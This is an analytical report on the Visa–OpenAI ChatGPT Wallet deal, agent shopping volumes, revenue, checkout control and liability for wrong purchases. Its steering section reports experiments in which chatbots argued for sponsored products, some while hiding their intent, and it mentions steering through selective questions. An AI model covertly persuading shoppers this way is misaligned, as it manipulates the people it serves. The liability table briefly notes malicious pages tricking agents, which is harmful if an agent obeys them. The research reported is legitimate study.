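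Identification mainly helps merchants that already want agent orders. It would address Amazon's complaint that agents hide what they are, but it wouldn't bring back lost advertising. It would also help merchants that want to keep agents out, since their software could recognise and refuse every ChatGPT agent. For United, a reliable signature might make it easier to give one company's agents written permission and keep the others out. OpenAI's agents therefore have to identify themselves to win over cautious merchants, even though this makes them easier to block.

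### How much reach the deal added

Compared with Instant Checkout, the deal probably opens far more shops to agents but adds much less to the share of spending they can reach. Instant Checkout had few merchants beyond Walmart and Etsy's sellers. A dot with a payment token can try to buy from any US web shop that takes cards, and most small shops have no obvious reason to turn away a paying customer. But Amazon, which wasn't part of Instant Checkout, is still out of reach, and United has closed its site to agents without its permission.

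Other networks' tokens and Stripe's virtual cards also let agents pay at the same checkouts, so Visa's more distinctive contribution would be getting merchants and banks to trust the agents. That is also the part with the least evidence so far.

OpenAI has not published the most useful number, which is how many separate merchants fulfilled at least one ChatGPT Wallet order in a given month. That count would exclude cafés, market stalls and websites that block agents, as well as United bookings that the airline later cancelled. A count of 10,000 would mean the wallet had reached far more merchants than Instant Checkout did, even though it would be fewer than one for every 17,000 locations that accept Visa.

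It would also help to know what share of users' purchase requests, not just approved orders, agents complete. Suppose users ask their dots to make 1,000 purchases. Websites turn the agent away 200 times, before the user can approve an order. Users approve the other 800 orders, and fraud checks reject 80. OpenAI could then report that 90% of approved orders went through, although only 72% of requests ended in a purchase.

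## How much spending agents are likely to carry

AI agents placed only about one in 6,150 orders in the 2026 holiday sales, although more than half of Black Friday shoppers used AI to choose what to buy, according to *More Than Half Of Shoppers Used AI On Black Friday* (Manic, 2026).

Statistics about AI shopping count three different kinds of purchase. Suppose someone asks ChatGPT which headphones to buy. If she later buys the recommended pair in a shop, AI influenced the purchase. If she clicks a link in ChatGPT and pays on the retailer's website, the purchase began with a click from a chatbot. If her agent fills the basket and pays after she approves, the agent completed the purchase. The Visa deal is about purchases that agents complete, which are by far the rarest of the three.

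### Purchases that AI influences

Birwadker's figure for Visa, more than one in five transactions, is for transactions influenced by AI. Axios quoted it without giving a sample or method. Salesforce, which sells sales software and AI agents to retailers, forecast a similar share for Cyber Week, the days around Black Friday and Cyber Monday. It expected AI to influence $75.8 billion of online sales worldwide, or 21% of the total, according to TMTPost's *赛富时预计2026年网络星期全球线上销售额达3570亿美元* (2026). Afterwards, The Agile Brand Guide's *The First Agentic Holiday Season* (2026) reported that one in five shoppers had started their Cyber Week shopping with AI.

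These figures are shares of different things (transactions, sales and shoppers), so they support each other less than they seem to. Someone who asks a chatbot about one of the ten gifts she buys counts as an AI shopper, but AI influenced only one of her ten purchases.

Salesforce also expected AI-influenced sales to grow by only 13%, although it found that AI traffic to retail sites had grown by 104%. If chatbots influenced most of those sales, the two growth rates would probably be closer. Salesforce's total may include sales influenced by the recommendation software that retailers have used on their own sites for years.

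Surveys that cover any use of AI produce higher numbers. The marketing-technology company Impact found that 69% of US consumers planned to use AI for their holiday shopping, according to EMARKETER's *Cyber Week will show how well retailers have adopted AI* (2026). The most popular uses were finding deals, comparing prices and summarising promotions, none of which involves payment.

Merchants can't easily check any of this against their own sales. PYMNTS's *The Agent Advantage* found that 90% of merchants saw signs of AI shopping, but none of those selling through their own websites or apps could consistently trace an AI-driven visit to a purchase.

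### Purchases that begin with a click

Adobe, which sells analytics software to retailers, has the largest dataset on clicks, covering more than a trillion visits to US retail sites. Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026) reported that visits from AI services rose 91% from the previous Cyber Monday and 1,373% over two years. These figures mean that visits grew almost eightfold in the first year and less than doubled in the second.

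But AI visitors were 72% more likely to buy than other visitors, up from 17% a year earlier. If 3% of ordinary visits ended in a purchase, about 5.2% of AI visits would. AI visits also brought in 103% more revenue per visit, so the average order must have been about 18% larger. In September, Adobe had found that AI visitors were 90% more likely to buy (Sugue, 2026, *AI traffic drives higher sales for US retail sites*). The gap may have narrowed on Cyber Monday because discounts make everyone more willing to buy.

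Adobe's comparison of visitors from chatbots with visitors from other sources, including social media and paid search, doesn't show that chatbots persuade people to buy. Someone who has already compared five pairs of headphones in ChatGPT is close to a decision when she clicks through to a store, while many visitors from social media are only looking around.

An academic study that separated these channels found weaker results for chatbots. *ChatGPT Referrals to E-Commerce Websites* (Kaiser and Schulze, 2025) used a year of data from 973 online shops with $20 billion in combined revenue. Visitors from ChatGPT were less likely to buy than those from ordinary search or affiliate links, and did better only than those from paid social media. The study compared about 50,000 purchases from ChatGPT with 164 million from other channels. Its data ended in mid-2025, and visitors from ChatGPT may have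 become more likely to buy since then, as Adobe's later figures suggest.

Purchases that begin with a click don't depend on the Visa deal, because the shopper pays on the retailer's site as usual. They may even compete with agents, since an agent saves the shopper only a minute or two if the click works well and the retailer already has her card on file.

### Purchases that an agent completes

The best count of completed purchases comes from Forter, one of the fraud-screening firms working with OpenAI on ChatGPT Wallet. *Agentic BFCM* (2026) covers Forter's merchants and includes only orders in which the agent did everything from finding the product to paying. During Cyber Week, agents placed 197 times as many orders as in the 2025 peak season. Their average order was $218, compared with $98 for people buying directly.

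Such a large multiple mostly reflects how few orders there were in 2025. Meta's Muse, which launched only in September 2026, placed 53% of agent orders in the last week of November. Huxiu's *美国黑五消费* (2026) says that better detection can also inflate growth figures. Agent visits are an even worse guide to spending. *Ecommerce confronts AI shopping agents ahead of holiday season* (Angelo, 2026) reports that the security company Cheq recorded a 100-fold rise in agent traffic, but an agent can visit ten shops and buy from one or none.

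Estimates of agents' share of orders vary widely. Huxiu, citing Forter's data, put it at 0.4% of transactions and 0.2% of their value. Those figures are inconsistent with Forter's order sizes. If agents' orders are more than twice as large as other orders, 0.4% of transactions should be about 0.9% of the value. Manic's estimate of one order in 6,150 is 0.016% of orders, or about 0.04% of the value at Forter's order sizes. The estimates may cover different merchants or define an agent differently.

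Americans spent $48.6 billion online in the five days to Cyber Monday, according to Adobe. If agents' share of that was between 0.04% and 0.9%, they spent between $18 million and $430 million. Visa earns about 30 cents on every $100, so it would have earned at most $1.3 million from these purchases, even if all were made with Visa cards. Its total revenue over five ordinary days is about $630 million.

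ChatGPT Wallet accounted for only a small part of this. Forter attributes 18% of agent orders in the last week of November to ChatGPT, but says these went through the Agentic Commerce Protocol, which dots don't need because they can pay in an ordinary checkout. Forter attributes another 2% to ChatGPT Agent, which uses the store's own pages, and doesn't list dots separately. The wallet was two weeks old and open to few people, so its low numbers are a poor measure of demand. Luke Gebb of American Express told CNBC that the limited rollout was intentional and that OpenAI could "turn up the volume" when it chose, according to Inquisitr's *ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop and pay for Pro users* (2026).

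Forter's data supports OpenAI's decision to use ordinary checkouts. Agents placed 80% of their orders through stores' own pages in the week of 23 November, up from 15% in early September. Muse, which shops this way, probably accounts for most of the increase.

### Whether people will stop checking

People trust AI to recommend products more than they trust it to pay. In a Salesforce survey of 501 Australians, 78% trusted AI's recommendations and 37% had tried a personal AI agent, according to Dynamic Business' *Retailers using AI agents are seeing bigger baskets this Cyber Week*. In Visa's US survey, only 23% trusted generative AI to handle payments. The surveys covered different countries and asked different questions, but Forestell drew a similar distinction in June, telling Ortutay and Sweet that most people were comfortable shopping with AI, but that letting it buy "just requires a whole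 different level of trust". Grant (2026) wrote in *ChatGPT Adds Visa Integration for AI-Assisted Purchases* that it was unclear how often users want AI to buy things for them.

Forestell expected people to stop checking each purchase once they had approved enough of them, perhaps a thousand. Someone who sends an agent shopping once a week would need 19 years to approve that many, though he surely didn't mean the number as a precise threshold. If trust grows through repetition, people will probably stop checking frequent, cheap purchases first, such as groceries and coding services.

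So far, people don't seem to use agents mainly for small, routine purchases. In Forter's data for September to November, 28% of agent orders were over $200 and only 26% were under $50. Travel orders averaged $509. People have the most reason to check expensive purchases like these, and they make them too rarely to get used to approving them without looking.

OpenAI could already publish the share of baskets that users approve without changes, which would be useful evidence. A high share would be encouraging but not enough. If users approved 980 of 1,000 baskets and rejected 20 because the agent had chosen badly, removing user approval would turn those 20 mistakes into purchases. At Forter's average of $218, they would cost $4,360 before any refunds.

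Better evidence will come only after OpenAI lets users approve purchases in advance, as it plans to. The strongest evidence would be many users turning this on, keeping it on for several months and raising their spending limits. Returns and disputes would also have to stay about as low as for purchases that users check themselves. If people use it only for purchases like cat food, Forestell will have been right that the habit would form but wrong about how much it matters to Visa.

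### Forecasts for 2030

Forecasts for 2030 are far above today's volumes. McKinsey, which sells consulting to retailers and payment companies, estimated in *The agentic commerce opportunity* (2025) that agents could orchestrate up to $1 trillion of US consumer retail sales and $3 trillion to $5 trillion worldwide by 2030. Morgan Stanley (2025), which sells research and trading services to investors, expected agents to account for $190 billion to $385 billion of US online spending, or 10% to 20% of the market.

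McKinsey's forecast of what agents will "orchestrate" could include purchases where an agent finds the product and a person pays, so it may not be comparable with Forter's count. Morgan Stanley's range is easier to compare with the holiday figures. For agents to reach even 10% of online spending, their share would have to be at least 11 times the highest estimate for Cyber Week and nearly 280 times the lowest.

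Growth of 197 times in a year is a poor basis for a forecast because it started from almost nothing. Another year at that rate would take agents from 0.2% of online spending to 39%, well beyond what Morgan Stanley expects for 2030. The forecasts could still turn out right, but they depend on whether people adopt agents for ordinary shopping, and three months of Muse and two weeks of ChatGPT Wallet are too short a record to tell.

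If agent spending reached Morgan Stanley's highest forecast and every purchase were made with a Visa card, Visa would earn about $1.2 billion from that spending, or 2.5% of its current revenue.

### What Visa and OpenAI might earn

A simple formula gives a rough idea of what the wallet could bring each company:

users × share who buy × yearly spending per buyer × rate earned = yearly revenue

ChatGPT had nearly 100 million paying users at the end of September, according to Inquisitr. Suppose 20% of them each spend $1,000 a year through agents, which would cover between four and five purchases of the average size Forter measured. Their spending would total about $20 billion a year. Visa would earn about $60 million of that at 30 cents per $100. OpenAI would earn nothing on its current terms, but about $800 million if it brought back the 4% commission.

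The table adds a case with a slower start and one in which OpenAI opens the wallet to all its weekly users. The percentages compare each result with Visa's revenue of $45.9 billion and OpenAI's annualized revenue of about $50 billion.

| Users | Share who buy | Spending per buyer | Total spending | Visa at 0.3% | OpenAI at 0% | OpenAI at 4% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 5% | $200 | $1 billion | $3 million (0.01%) | $0 | $40 million (0.1%) |
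| 100 million | 20% | $1,000 | $20 billion | $60 million (0.1%) | $0 | $800 million (1.6%) |
| 1.2 billion | 10% | $1,000 | $120 billion | $360 million (0.8%) | $0 | $4.8 billion (9.6%) |

The shares and spending levels are assumptions, and even the first row goes well beyond the wallet's current reach. But at any level of spending, OpenAI would earn 13 times as much as Visa with a 4% commission, and the same as Visa with a 0.3% commission. Without a commission or some other fee, OpenAI earns nothing directly from the purchases.

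### New and diverted spending

The table overstates what Visa stands to gain. It counts every purchase as if it were made on a Visa card, and it includes diverted purchases, which bring Visa nothing extra because buyers would have made them on the same card without an agent.

Suppose a shopper's dot buys $150 headphones with her Visa card. Whether Visa gains depends on what she would otherwise have done with the money:

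| Without the agent | Visa's extra revenue |
|---|---|
| She buys the headphones online with the same Visa card | None |
| She buys them in a shop with cash | Its full fee on the purchase |
| She buys them with a Mastercard | Its full fee on the purchase |
| She spends the money at a restaurant with her Visa card | Almost none |
| She leaves the money in her savings account | Its full fee on the purchase |

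New spending is hard to measure because one purchase can replace another. If someone buys headphones with money they would have spent at a restaurant, the headphone shop gains a sale, but Visa only sees the money move from one merchant to another. For Visa, spending is new only if it would not otherwise have gone on any Visa card. A coding agent might create new spending by buying a small service that its owner would never have opened an account for.

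If half of the $120 billion in the last scenario goes on Visa cards, and a tenth of that half is new, Visa gains revenue on $6 billion. That revenue is $18 million a year, or 0.04% of Visa's total. OpenAI's $4.8 billion doesn't shrink in the same way, because OpenAI could charge a commission on diverted purchases too.

Even if people stopped checking their agents' purchases, Visa's gain would be limited. An agent that reorders detergent without asking handles more of the household's purchases, but the household would have bought the detergent anyway, most likely on a card.

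Some evidence suggests that shoppers who use AI spend more. PYMNTS's *Black Friday's Biggest Spenders Let AI Lead the Way* (2026) reported that heavy users of AI expected to spend 46% more than the average shopper, and that nearly half had bought more items than on the previous Black Friday. But it also reported that these shoppers had bigger budgets. People who plan to buy a lot have more reason to ask AI for help, so the AI may have had little effect on how much they spent. Forter's $218 average has a similar weakness, since travel is expensive whether or not an agent books it.

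A better test would compare people's total card spending before and after they get the wallet with that of similar people who don't have it yet. A card issuer such as American Express could run this test, but a headphone shop couldn't because it sees only its own sales. OpenAI is opening the wallet in stages, so for now many similar cardholders still don't have it. If the first group's total spending doesn't rise by more than the second's, the agents are mostly diverting purchases. Even a clear rise on American Express cards could include spending that people had moved from their Visa cards.

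## Who controls the checkout

In ChatGPT Wallet, OpenAI controls most of what happens before a payment, and the card networks control most of what happens to it. OpenAI's part could be worth much more. A company that influences which headphones people buy could charge the seller several dollars, while Visa earns about 25 cents whichever pair they choose.

The Next Web called the rush of agent-payment deals a "land grab" for the moment when an AI buys something. Each purchase involves several decisions, and different companies make them.

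| Decision | Who makes it in ChatGPT Wallet | What is unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Which merchant gets the order | The dot proposes one and the user approves; the merchant can refuse | How dots rank merchants |
| Which card pays | The user | Which card the wallet offers first |
| Who sees the purchase data | OpenAI sees the request and the basket; Visa sees the merchant and the amount | What OpenAI keeps, shares or uses for ads |
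| What the purchase costs the merchant | Visa sets its card fees; OpenAI sets its commission, now zero | Whether Visa and OpenAI pay each other |
| Whether the arrangement continues | Presumably either company can end it | Notice periods and penalties |

### Which card pays

The user sees the selected card before approving a purchase and can change it, but many people will accept whichever card is already on the screen. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published how the wallet selects a card when someone has saved several.

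A better place on that screen would be worth more to a bank than to Visa. Suppose people spend $20 billion a year through the wallet, and being the default moves a tenth of that spending from other networks' cards to one bank's Visa cards. At 25 cents per $150 spent, Visa would earn about $3.3 million more. The bank would collect about $40 million in interchange at 2%, and would keep $10 million after paying rewards of 1.5%. It might also earn interest from customers who don't pay their balances in full.

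Banks were already thinking about who controls the checkout before the Visa deal. In an article about OpenAI's earlier agreement with PayPal, the credit card site CardRates wrote that issuers would want their cards to stay "top-of-wallet" and suggested that some might need their own integrations to remain the default.

The choice of card will matter more once users can delegate purchases fully. OpenAI hasn't explained who would choose the card then. A dot could pick the card with the best rewards each time, using one for groceries and another for flights. That would benefit the user and make banks compete for every purchase. A dot could also favour a bank that paid OpenAI, and a user who never saw the choice would find this hard to notice.

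### Who sees the purchase data

OpenAI learns the most about a purchase. Suppose a user asks a dot for headphones for a long flight, rejects two pairs as too heavy and buys a third. The shop knows which pair it sold, and Visa knows the shop, the amount and the time. OpenAI also knows why the user wanted headphones and why they rejected the other two pairs.

Visa is trying to collect more data than it does from an ordinary payment. In an interview with Fortune (2026), Forestell said Visa was "modifying our whole token framework and data capture process" to prevent mismatches between what the consumer intended and what the merchant processed. It is unclear whether OpenAI sends Visa the contents of the basket or its record of the user's approval.

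Banks may do better under ChatGPT Wallet than they would have under the PayPal arrangement. CardRates warned that issuers could lose details they use for fraud detection and rewards, because some purchases would appear only as "PayPal". A dot pays the shop directly with a card token, so the bank should still see the shop's name.

OpenAI doesn't appear to have published how long it keeps records of wallet purchases or whether it uses them for advertising. Those records could help it tell which ads led to a sale.

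### Who sets the fees

Visa sets its network fees and the standard interchange rates that banks collect. It can also charge every merchant that takes its cards, because the merchants' processors pass the fees on. OpenAI has no similar way to charge merchants that have not signed a contract with it.

In theory, Visa could add a fee for purchases by agents and give part of it to OpenAI. A fee of 0.5% would be 75 cents on the $150 headphones. Neither company has suggested this, and it would give more merchants a reason to block agents. But it is one of the few ways OpenAI could collect money from a shop's ordinary checkout, and OpenAI would need the networks' help.

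### Three networks in one wallet

OpenAI has a strong position because American Express, Mastercard and Visa now compete inside its product. If Visa asked for better terms, OpenAI could show another card first or give another network earlier access to new features. By early December, American Express had announced its extension to Plus subscribers, while Visa had announced nothing comparable.

OpenAI also decides who gets the wallet, which products include it and when users can delegate purchases. Visa can offer its tokens and spending controls, but it can't make them available to ChatGPT's users without OpenAI. In June Visa promised merchant limits and spending caps, but OpenAI launched in November without either.

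But OpenAI would find it difficult to drop Visa altogether. Suppose 1,000 wallet users want headphones, and 600 of them have saved only a Visa card. If OpenAI dropped Visa, perhaps 400 of the 600 would buy on the shop's website with the same card. Visa would still earn its 25 cents on each of those orders, but OpenAI would lose them. The other 200 might add a different card, which would cost Visa about $50 in total.

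A break would therefore hurt OpenAI's product more than Visa's income. OpenAI could limit the damage by using Stripe's virtual cards, as Meta does for Muse, and charging the user's Visa card through Stripe. Visa would probably still earn a fee on that charge. Because there are so many ways around a break, neither company would gain much by threatening one.

### What Visa can offer every assistant

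Visa argues that it doesn't need ChatGPT to become the most popular assistant, because it plans to supply other AI platforms too and whichever assistant people choose will need to accept Visa cards. Forter's figures from late November support this argument, since Meta's Muse placed more than half of agent orders and ChatGPT about a fifth. Visa can earn from both companies' agents, while OpenAI earns nothing when people use Muse.

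Visa also has relationships with thousands of banks, which OpenAI would struggle to replace. Banks approve or decline purchases made by AI agents, and some are wary. Constantin reports that JPMorgan, one of the largest American card issuers, is blocking agents, though apparently only from its own websites and not from making purchases with its customers' cards. If a large bank started declining agents' payments, Visa would be better placed than OpenAI to persuade it to stop.

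Mastercard can make the same argument, which weakens Visa's. Both networks can supply every assistant and have agreements with most banks, so Visa is indispensable only for Visa cards.

Merchants can also identify agents without Visa. OpenAI asks merchants in its playbook to recognise Web Bot Auth, a method for verifying signed requests from bots, according to Pogorelec. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol builds on this method but isn't needed to use it. OpenAI is therefore in a strong position against any one network, but not against all three together, where its position is weak. It can bargain over placement and timing, but it probably can't make the networks give up much of their fees.

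### What Apple Pay suggests

Apple Pay is the closest precedent for a popular technology company putting its own wallet between cardholders and card networks. It launched in 2014 with the same three networks as ChatGPT Wallet. Birwadker made the same comparison for Visa in his interview with Axios. He was talking about the user experience, but the fees are a more useful guide to bargaining power.

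Apple doesn't publish what it charges banks, but in its 2024 competition suit against the company, the US Justice Department put the fee at 0.15% of each credit card purchase. On the $150 headphones, that would be 22.5 cents, almost as much as Visa earns. The issuing bank pays the fee out of the roughly $3.00 it receives in interchange, so the shop's costs don't change.

If OpenAI charged the same rate, it would earn $30 million a year on $20 billion of credit card purchases. The old 4% commission would bring in $800 million on the same purchases. To earn $500 million, or 1% of its annualised revenue, OpenAI would need about $333 billion of purchases, or $278 per weekly ChatGPT user. A fee like Apple's would be easier to collect than a commission because merchants wouldn't have to agree to it, but it would add little to OpenAI's revenue.

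Even that may be optimistic. For most of Apple Pay's first decade, American banks had no other way to let customers pay by tapping an iPhone, so refusing Apple's fee meant giving up those payments. The Justice Department said in the same suit that Google and Samsung charged banks nothing for their wallets. Apple's ability to charge a fee therefore seems to have come as much from its control of the phone as from the wallet. OpenAI has no comparable control over where people shop. If a bank refused to pay OpenAI, customers could still use its card in any browser and in other companies' assistants.

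Apple Pay also did Visa little visible harm. Visa's revenue rose from $12.7 billion in the 2014 financial year to $40.0 billion in 2025, though part of the increase came from buying Visa Europe in 2016. Apple Pay took its fee from the banks rather than from Visa's own fees. Visa has good reason to hope for the same result with ChatGPT.

The comparison with Apple Pay fails in one important respect, because a dot helps people decide what to buy, while Apple Pay users have already decided by the time they pay. This gives OpenAI a source of influence that Apple Pay never had.

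### How agents choose products

Experiments show that small changes can have a large effect on what AI agents buy. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a mock online shop that showed an agent eight products in two rows of four. The products came from Amazon listings in eight categories, such as toothpaste and fitness watches. The researchers shuffled the positions, changed prices and ratings, and added badges at random. Each model made nearly 4,000 choices, so they could separate the effect of each change from product quality.

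The table gives their estimates for a product that an agent would otherwise choose 10% of the time.

| Change to the listing | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| Rating 0.1 stars higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| "Overall Pick" badge | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |

The agents' choices also depended on a product's position on the page. Claude Sonnet 4 chose a product about five times as often in the middle of the top row as in the bottom right corner. For that model and GPT-4.1, moving a product from the bottom row to the top offset roughly a doubling of its price. Telling agents to ignore position made little difference, and the effects persisted when the researchers replaced the web page with a plain list of product data.

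The retailer controls much of this when a dot shops on its site, because it chooses the layout and awards the badges. Sellers also have some influence through their product descriptions. When the researchers had another AI rewrite one product's description, the product's market share rose by an average of 2.7 to 5.6 percentage points, depending on the buying agent, though about a quarter of the rewrites produced a clear gain.

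But OpenAI chooses the model, and its choice can shift sales between sellers even if nobody intends that. An update to Gemini 2.5 Flash switched its preference from the bottom row to the top row. If a model that handled many purchases changed in this way, some shops could suddenly lose orders without changing anything themselves.

These models are now well over a year old, and dots may behave differently. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) found a much weaker preference for position, though some of the models it tested were even older. Agents chose the first of two options in 56.3% of 14,976 trials, compared with the 50% expected if position had no effect. For models whose choices responded to price, being first was worth at most 3.2% of the price, or $4.80 on the headphones. The preference was much stronger when the agents looked at images. The effect evidently depends heavily on the model and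 on how the shop presents its products, so neither study gives a reliable number for ChatGPT Wallet.

### What deliberate steering could be worth

Those experiments measured biases that nobody had deliberately introduced. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested what happens when a chatbot tries to sell particular products. The researchers asked 2,012 regular eBook readers to choose a free book, using either a search page or a chatbot, and had secretly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored. The chatbots ran on five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

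| How the sponsored books appeared | People who chose one |
|---|---|
| First in search results | 22.4% |
| First in the chatbot's list, described neutrally | 26.8% |
| The chatbot argued for them | 61.2% |
| The chatbot argued for them, with a warning and labels | 55.5% |
| The chatbot argued for them but hid its intent | 40.7% |

Only 22% of participants reported any bias when the chatbot argued openly for the sponsored books, and 15% did when it hid its intent. People who had talked to a persuasive chatbot were about as willing as the others to keep their book instead of taking $1. After the researchers explained the experiment, the share who kept their book fell by only about five percentage points.

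If headphone sellers could get the same result, they would have reason to pay a lot for it. Suppose 1,000 people each buy a $150 pair, and the seller makes $45 on each sale. Sponsored sellers would get 224 of the orders at the search rate and 612 if the chatbot argued for their products. The 388 extra orders would be worth $17,460 to them. OpenAI would earn $6,000 from its old commission on all 1,000 purchases, and Visa would earn about $250.

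Real shoppers would probably be harder to influence than people choosing a free eBook, and sellers wouldn't hand over all their extra profit. But even a tenth of that amount would be about seven times Visa's revenue.

An agent can also steer people by choosing what to ask them. If it asks a headphone buyer about noise cancelling and never mentions battery life, it may lead them towards a different pair without praising either. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) studies this possibility with simulated shoppers, so it shows how such steering could work but not how often it would influence real people.

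Most of OpenAI's influence over what people buy doesn't come from the Visa deal, because ChatGPT could recommend products such as headphones long before it could pay for them. The ability to pay adds to that influence by letting the agent choose the shop as well, and by showing OpenAI which recommendations end in a purchase.

### What OpenAI says about ranking and ads

OpenAI's stated policy rules out the most profitable kind of steering. When it announced ads for ChatGPT in January 2026, it said they wouldn't influence the chatbot's answers and that it would label them and keep them separate. The condition in the eBook experiment closest to this policy is the chatbot that listed sponsored books first but described them neutrally. It did little better than search, and the difference could have been due to chance.

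If OpenAI keeps its promise to separate ads from answers, it gives up most of what it could gain from steering users toward products. That promise also protects users much more than the promise to label ads, since labels made little difference when the chatbot argued for a product.

OpenAI kept more discretion over how it ranks merchants. When it launched Instant Checkout in September 2025, it said product results were unsponsored and ranked by relevance. But when several merchants sold the same product, it could consider whether they offered Instant Checkout, along with price, quality and availability. This is defensible because users want purchases to go through, but it also meant a merchant could improve its ranking by joining a programme that charged 4%.

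The same issue could return with dots. It makes sense for a dot to favor shops where its payments succeed, but OpenAI also has a reason to favor shops that might one day pay it a commission. The user would see the same recommendation either way. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a policy on how dots choose between merchants. Such a policy would be the most useful document for judging how the company intends to use its position.

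### The Justice Department's case against Visa

Two long-running US cases could limit what Visa can offer OpenAI, although neither is about AI agents. In September 2024 the Justice Department sued Visa, accusing it of penalising merchants and banks that sent debit payments over other networks. The department said Visa handled more than 60% of American debit transactions and collected over $7 billion a year in fees on them.

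The department also accused Visa of paying possible rivals, including Apple, PayPal and Square, to work with it instead of competing. Visa denies breaking the law. In June 2025, a judge refused to dismiss the case.

A related suit by Visa's shareholders failed in June 2026. Law360's *Visa Beats Securities Class Action, For Good* reported that the shareholders hadn't shown that Visa's alleged omissions caused their losses. The ruling didn't decide whether Visa's debit practices were lawful. The government's case seems to have had no verdict or settlement by early December.

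OpenAI could become the kind of rival the department described. It has a large audience and could add bank payments to its wallet, so Visa might want to pay it not to compete. There is no evidence that the June deal contains such a term, but the companies haven't published the contract. Such a term is possible even though the wallet also accepts Mastercard and American Express. Apple Pay accepts all three networks' cards too, and the department was concerned that Visa's payments discouraged Apple from building an alternative to the card networks. While the case is open, Visa has a strong reason not to ask OpenAI for a similar promise.

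### The merchants' settlement

The other case is the merchants' fight over interchange, which has lasted more than 20 years. On 9 June 2026, the day before Visa and OpenAI announced their deal, Judge Brian Cogan gave preliminary approval to the merchants' settlement with Visa and Mastercard. It would cover about 12 million merchants and replace a version that the court rejected in June 2024, according to *Court approves Visa-Mastercard settlement* (Dautner, 2026).

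News reports value the Visa and Mastercard swipe-fee settlement very differently. BNN Bloomberg's *Visa, Mastercard US$38 billion swipe fee settlement wins U.S. judge’s approval* (2026) puts it at US$38 billion, while Law360's *$200B Visa, Mastercard Swipe-Fee Deal Gets Initial Approval* puts it at $200 billion, presumably because Law360 counts more of the possible savings. Levine (2026), in *Visa, Mastercard Swipe-Fee Settlement*, explains that the $38 billion is an estimate of what merchants would save, and that there is no cash fund for them to claim from.

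The settlement isn't final. *Why there's no end to Visa and Mastercard's fee battles with merchants* (Adams, 2026) reported that retail lobbyists objected within hours and analysts predicted an appeal. Cogan said it was too soon to know whether the objections were widespread or came from "a vocal minority", Law360 reported. On 18 November, Radar Digital's *Visa and Mastercard back US$ 38 billion settlement* reported that the networks were still seeking the court's approval.

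Under the terms that Visa and Mastercard announced in November 2025, interchange would fall by 0.1 percentage points for five years. The bank would receive $2.85 from the headphone purchase instead of $3.00, so it would have slightly less to share with OpenAI.

Merchants would also be able to refuse some categories of card, such as premium rewards cards, while accepting others from the same network. This could give OpenAI more influence over which card people use. If a shop refused a user's rewards card, her dot would have to suggest another, possibly from a different bank or network.

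## Who bears the cost of a wrong purchase

When an agent's purchase goes wrong, the merchant or the user usually bears the loss, rather than Visa or OpenAI. Both companies' gains therefore depend on merchants and banks accepting a risk they can refuse.

A small share of bad orders would be enough to put shops off. Suppose agents place 1,000 orders for the $150 headphones at one shop, and 100 of those are sales it would not otherwise have made. At a profit of $45 each, the extra sales earn the shop $4,500. Each dispute it loses without getting the headphones back costs it $165, assuming a $15 dispute fee on top of the refund. If agents cause 28 extra disputes of this kind, or 2.8% of orders, the shop would have done better to block the agents.

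A bank can absorb fewer wrong purchases. On a $150 purchase, it earns $3.00 in interchange and keeps about 75 cents after paying rewards of 1.5%, so absorbing the loss on one such purchase cancels its income from 200 others.

### How Visa decides a dispute

A cardholder disputes a charge with the bank that issued her card. The bank picks one of Visa's dispute categories, such as fraud or goods not received, and takes the money back through the network. The shop can accept this or send evidence that the charge was valid. If the two sides still disagree, Visa decides the dispute.

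Forestell told Ortutay and Sweet that Visa would apply its usual tests to agent purchases, checking whether the consumer intended to buy and whether the merchant processed the purchase correctly. He conceded that a purchase could pass both tests even though "something happened in the middle that caused a problem".

In *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, Wagman (2026) calls such purchases "authorized, delivered, and wrong". In her example, an agent with a $5,000 holiday budget books nonrefundable flights for the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach, and every merchant supplies what the agent ordered.

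The table shows who would probably pay in three cases.

| What goes wrong | Who probably pays | What the rules leave open |
|---|---|---|
| The agent buys the wrong item | The user, or the shop if it accepts a return or loses a credit card dispute | Whether OpenAI owes the user anything |
| The user denies approving the purchase | The shop, unless it can prove that she did | Whether the wallet's security check moves the loss to the bank |
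| A malicious web page tricks the agent | The shop, its processor or the user, depending on the trick | Whether a tricked agent still has the user's authority |

### The agent buys the wrong item

Suppose a user asks for noise-cancelling headphones and her dot picks a similar pair without that feature. She misses the mistake and approves the basket. She authorised the charge, and the shop delivered what she approved. Her card's usual protections still apply, but Newsroom America's example of an eligible dispute is a defective item. Her headphones work, so her best hope is the shop's returns policy.

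If OpenAI lets users delegate purchases fully, a user may never see the basket. US law would probably still treat the purchase as authorised, according to the law firm Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026). Under Regulation E, which covers debit cards, a consumer who gives an agent her credentials is presumed to have authorised its payments, even those outside her instructions. Under Regulation Z, which covers credit cards, a purchase is authorised if whoever made it had actual, implied or apparent authority. Goodwin thinks this arguably covers an agent that exceeded its instructions.

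*When the First Agent Purchase Gets Disputed*, a newsletter from the technology company TinyFish, quotes Visa's rules as also making the cardholder responsible for an agent's actions "as if the cardholder initiated the transaction".

But federal law lets credit card users dispute charges for goods that they didn't accept or that the seller didn't deliver as agreed. Goodwin expects some claims to be "buyer's remorse dressed up as a Regulation Z dispute". When such a claim succeeds, the merchant bears the loss in practice. The same mistake could therefore cost the user $150 if she paid by debit card and the shop $150 if she paid by credit card.

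Some shops may refund the buyer without a dispute. Matt Maher, who runs the research firm M7 Innovations, said that if his agent bought him an unwanted blazer from Gap, he would probably still expect Gap to refund it (Kahn, 2026, *AI shopping agents are coming. No one is ready for them*). He called this "perceptual liability" and didn't think a merchant's terms and conditions would protect it.

It is much less clear whether OpenAI owes the user anything. Goodwin gives the example of a flight that meets every instruction but leaves one hour to clear customs, recheck bags and catch the connection. The user could argue that the instructions implied a usable ticket. The statutes don't settle such a claim against the company behind the agent, so the result would depend on what the user said, how the agent interpreted it and what records exist.

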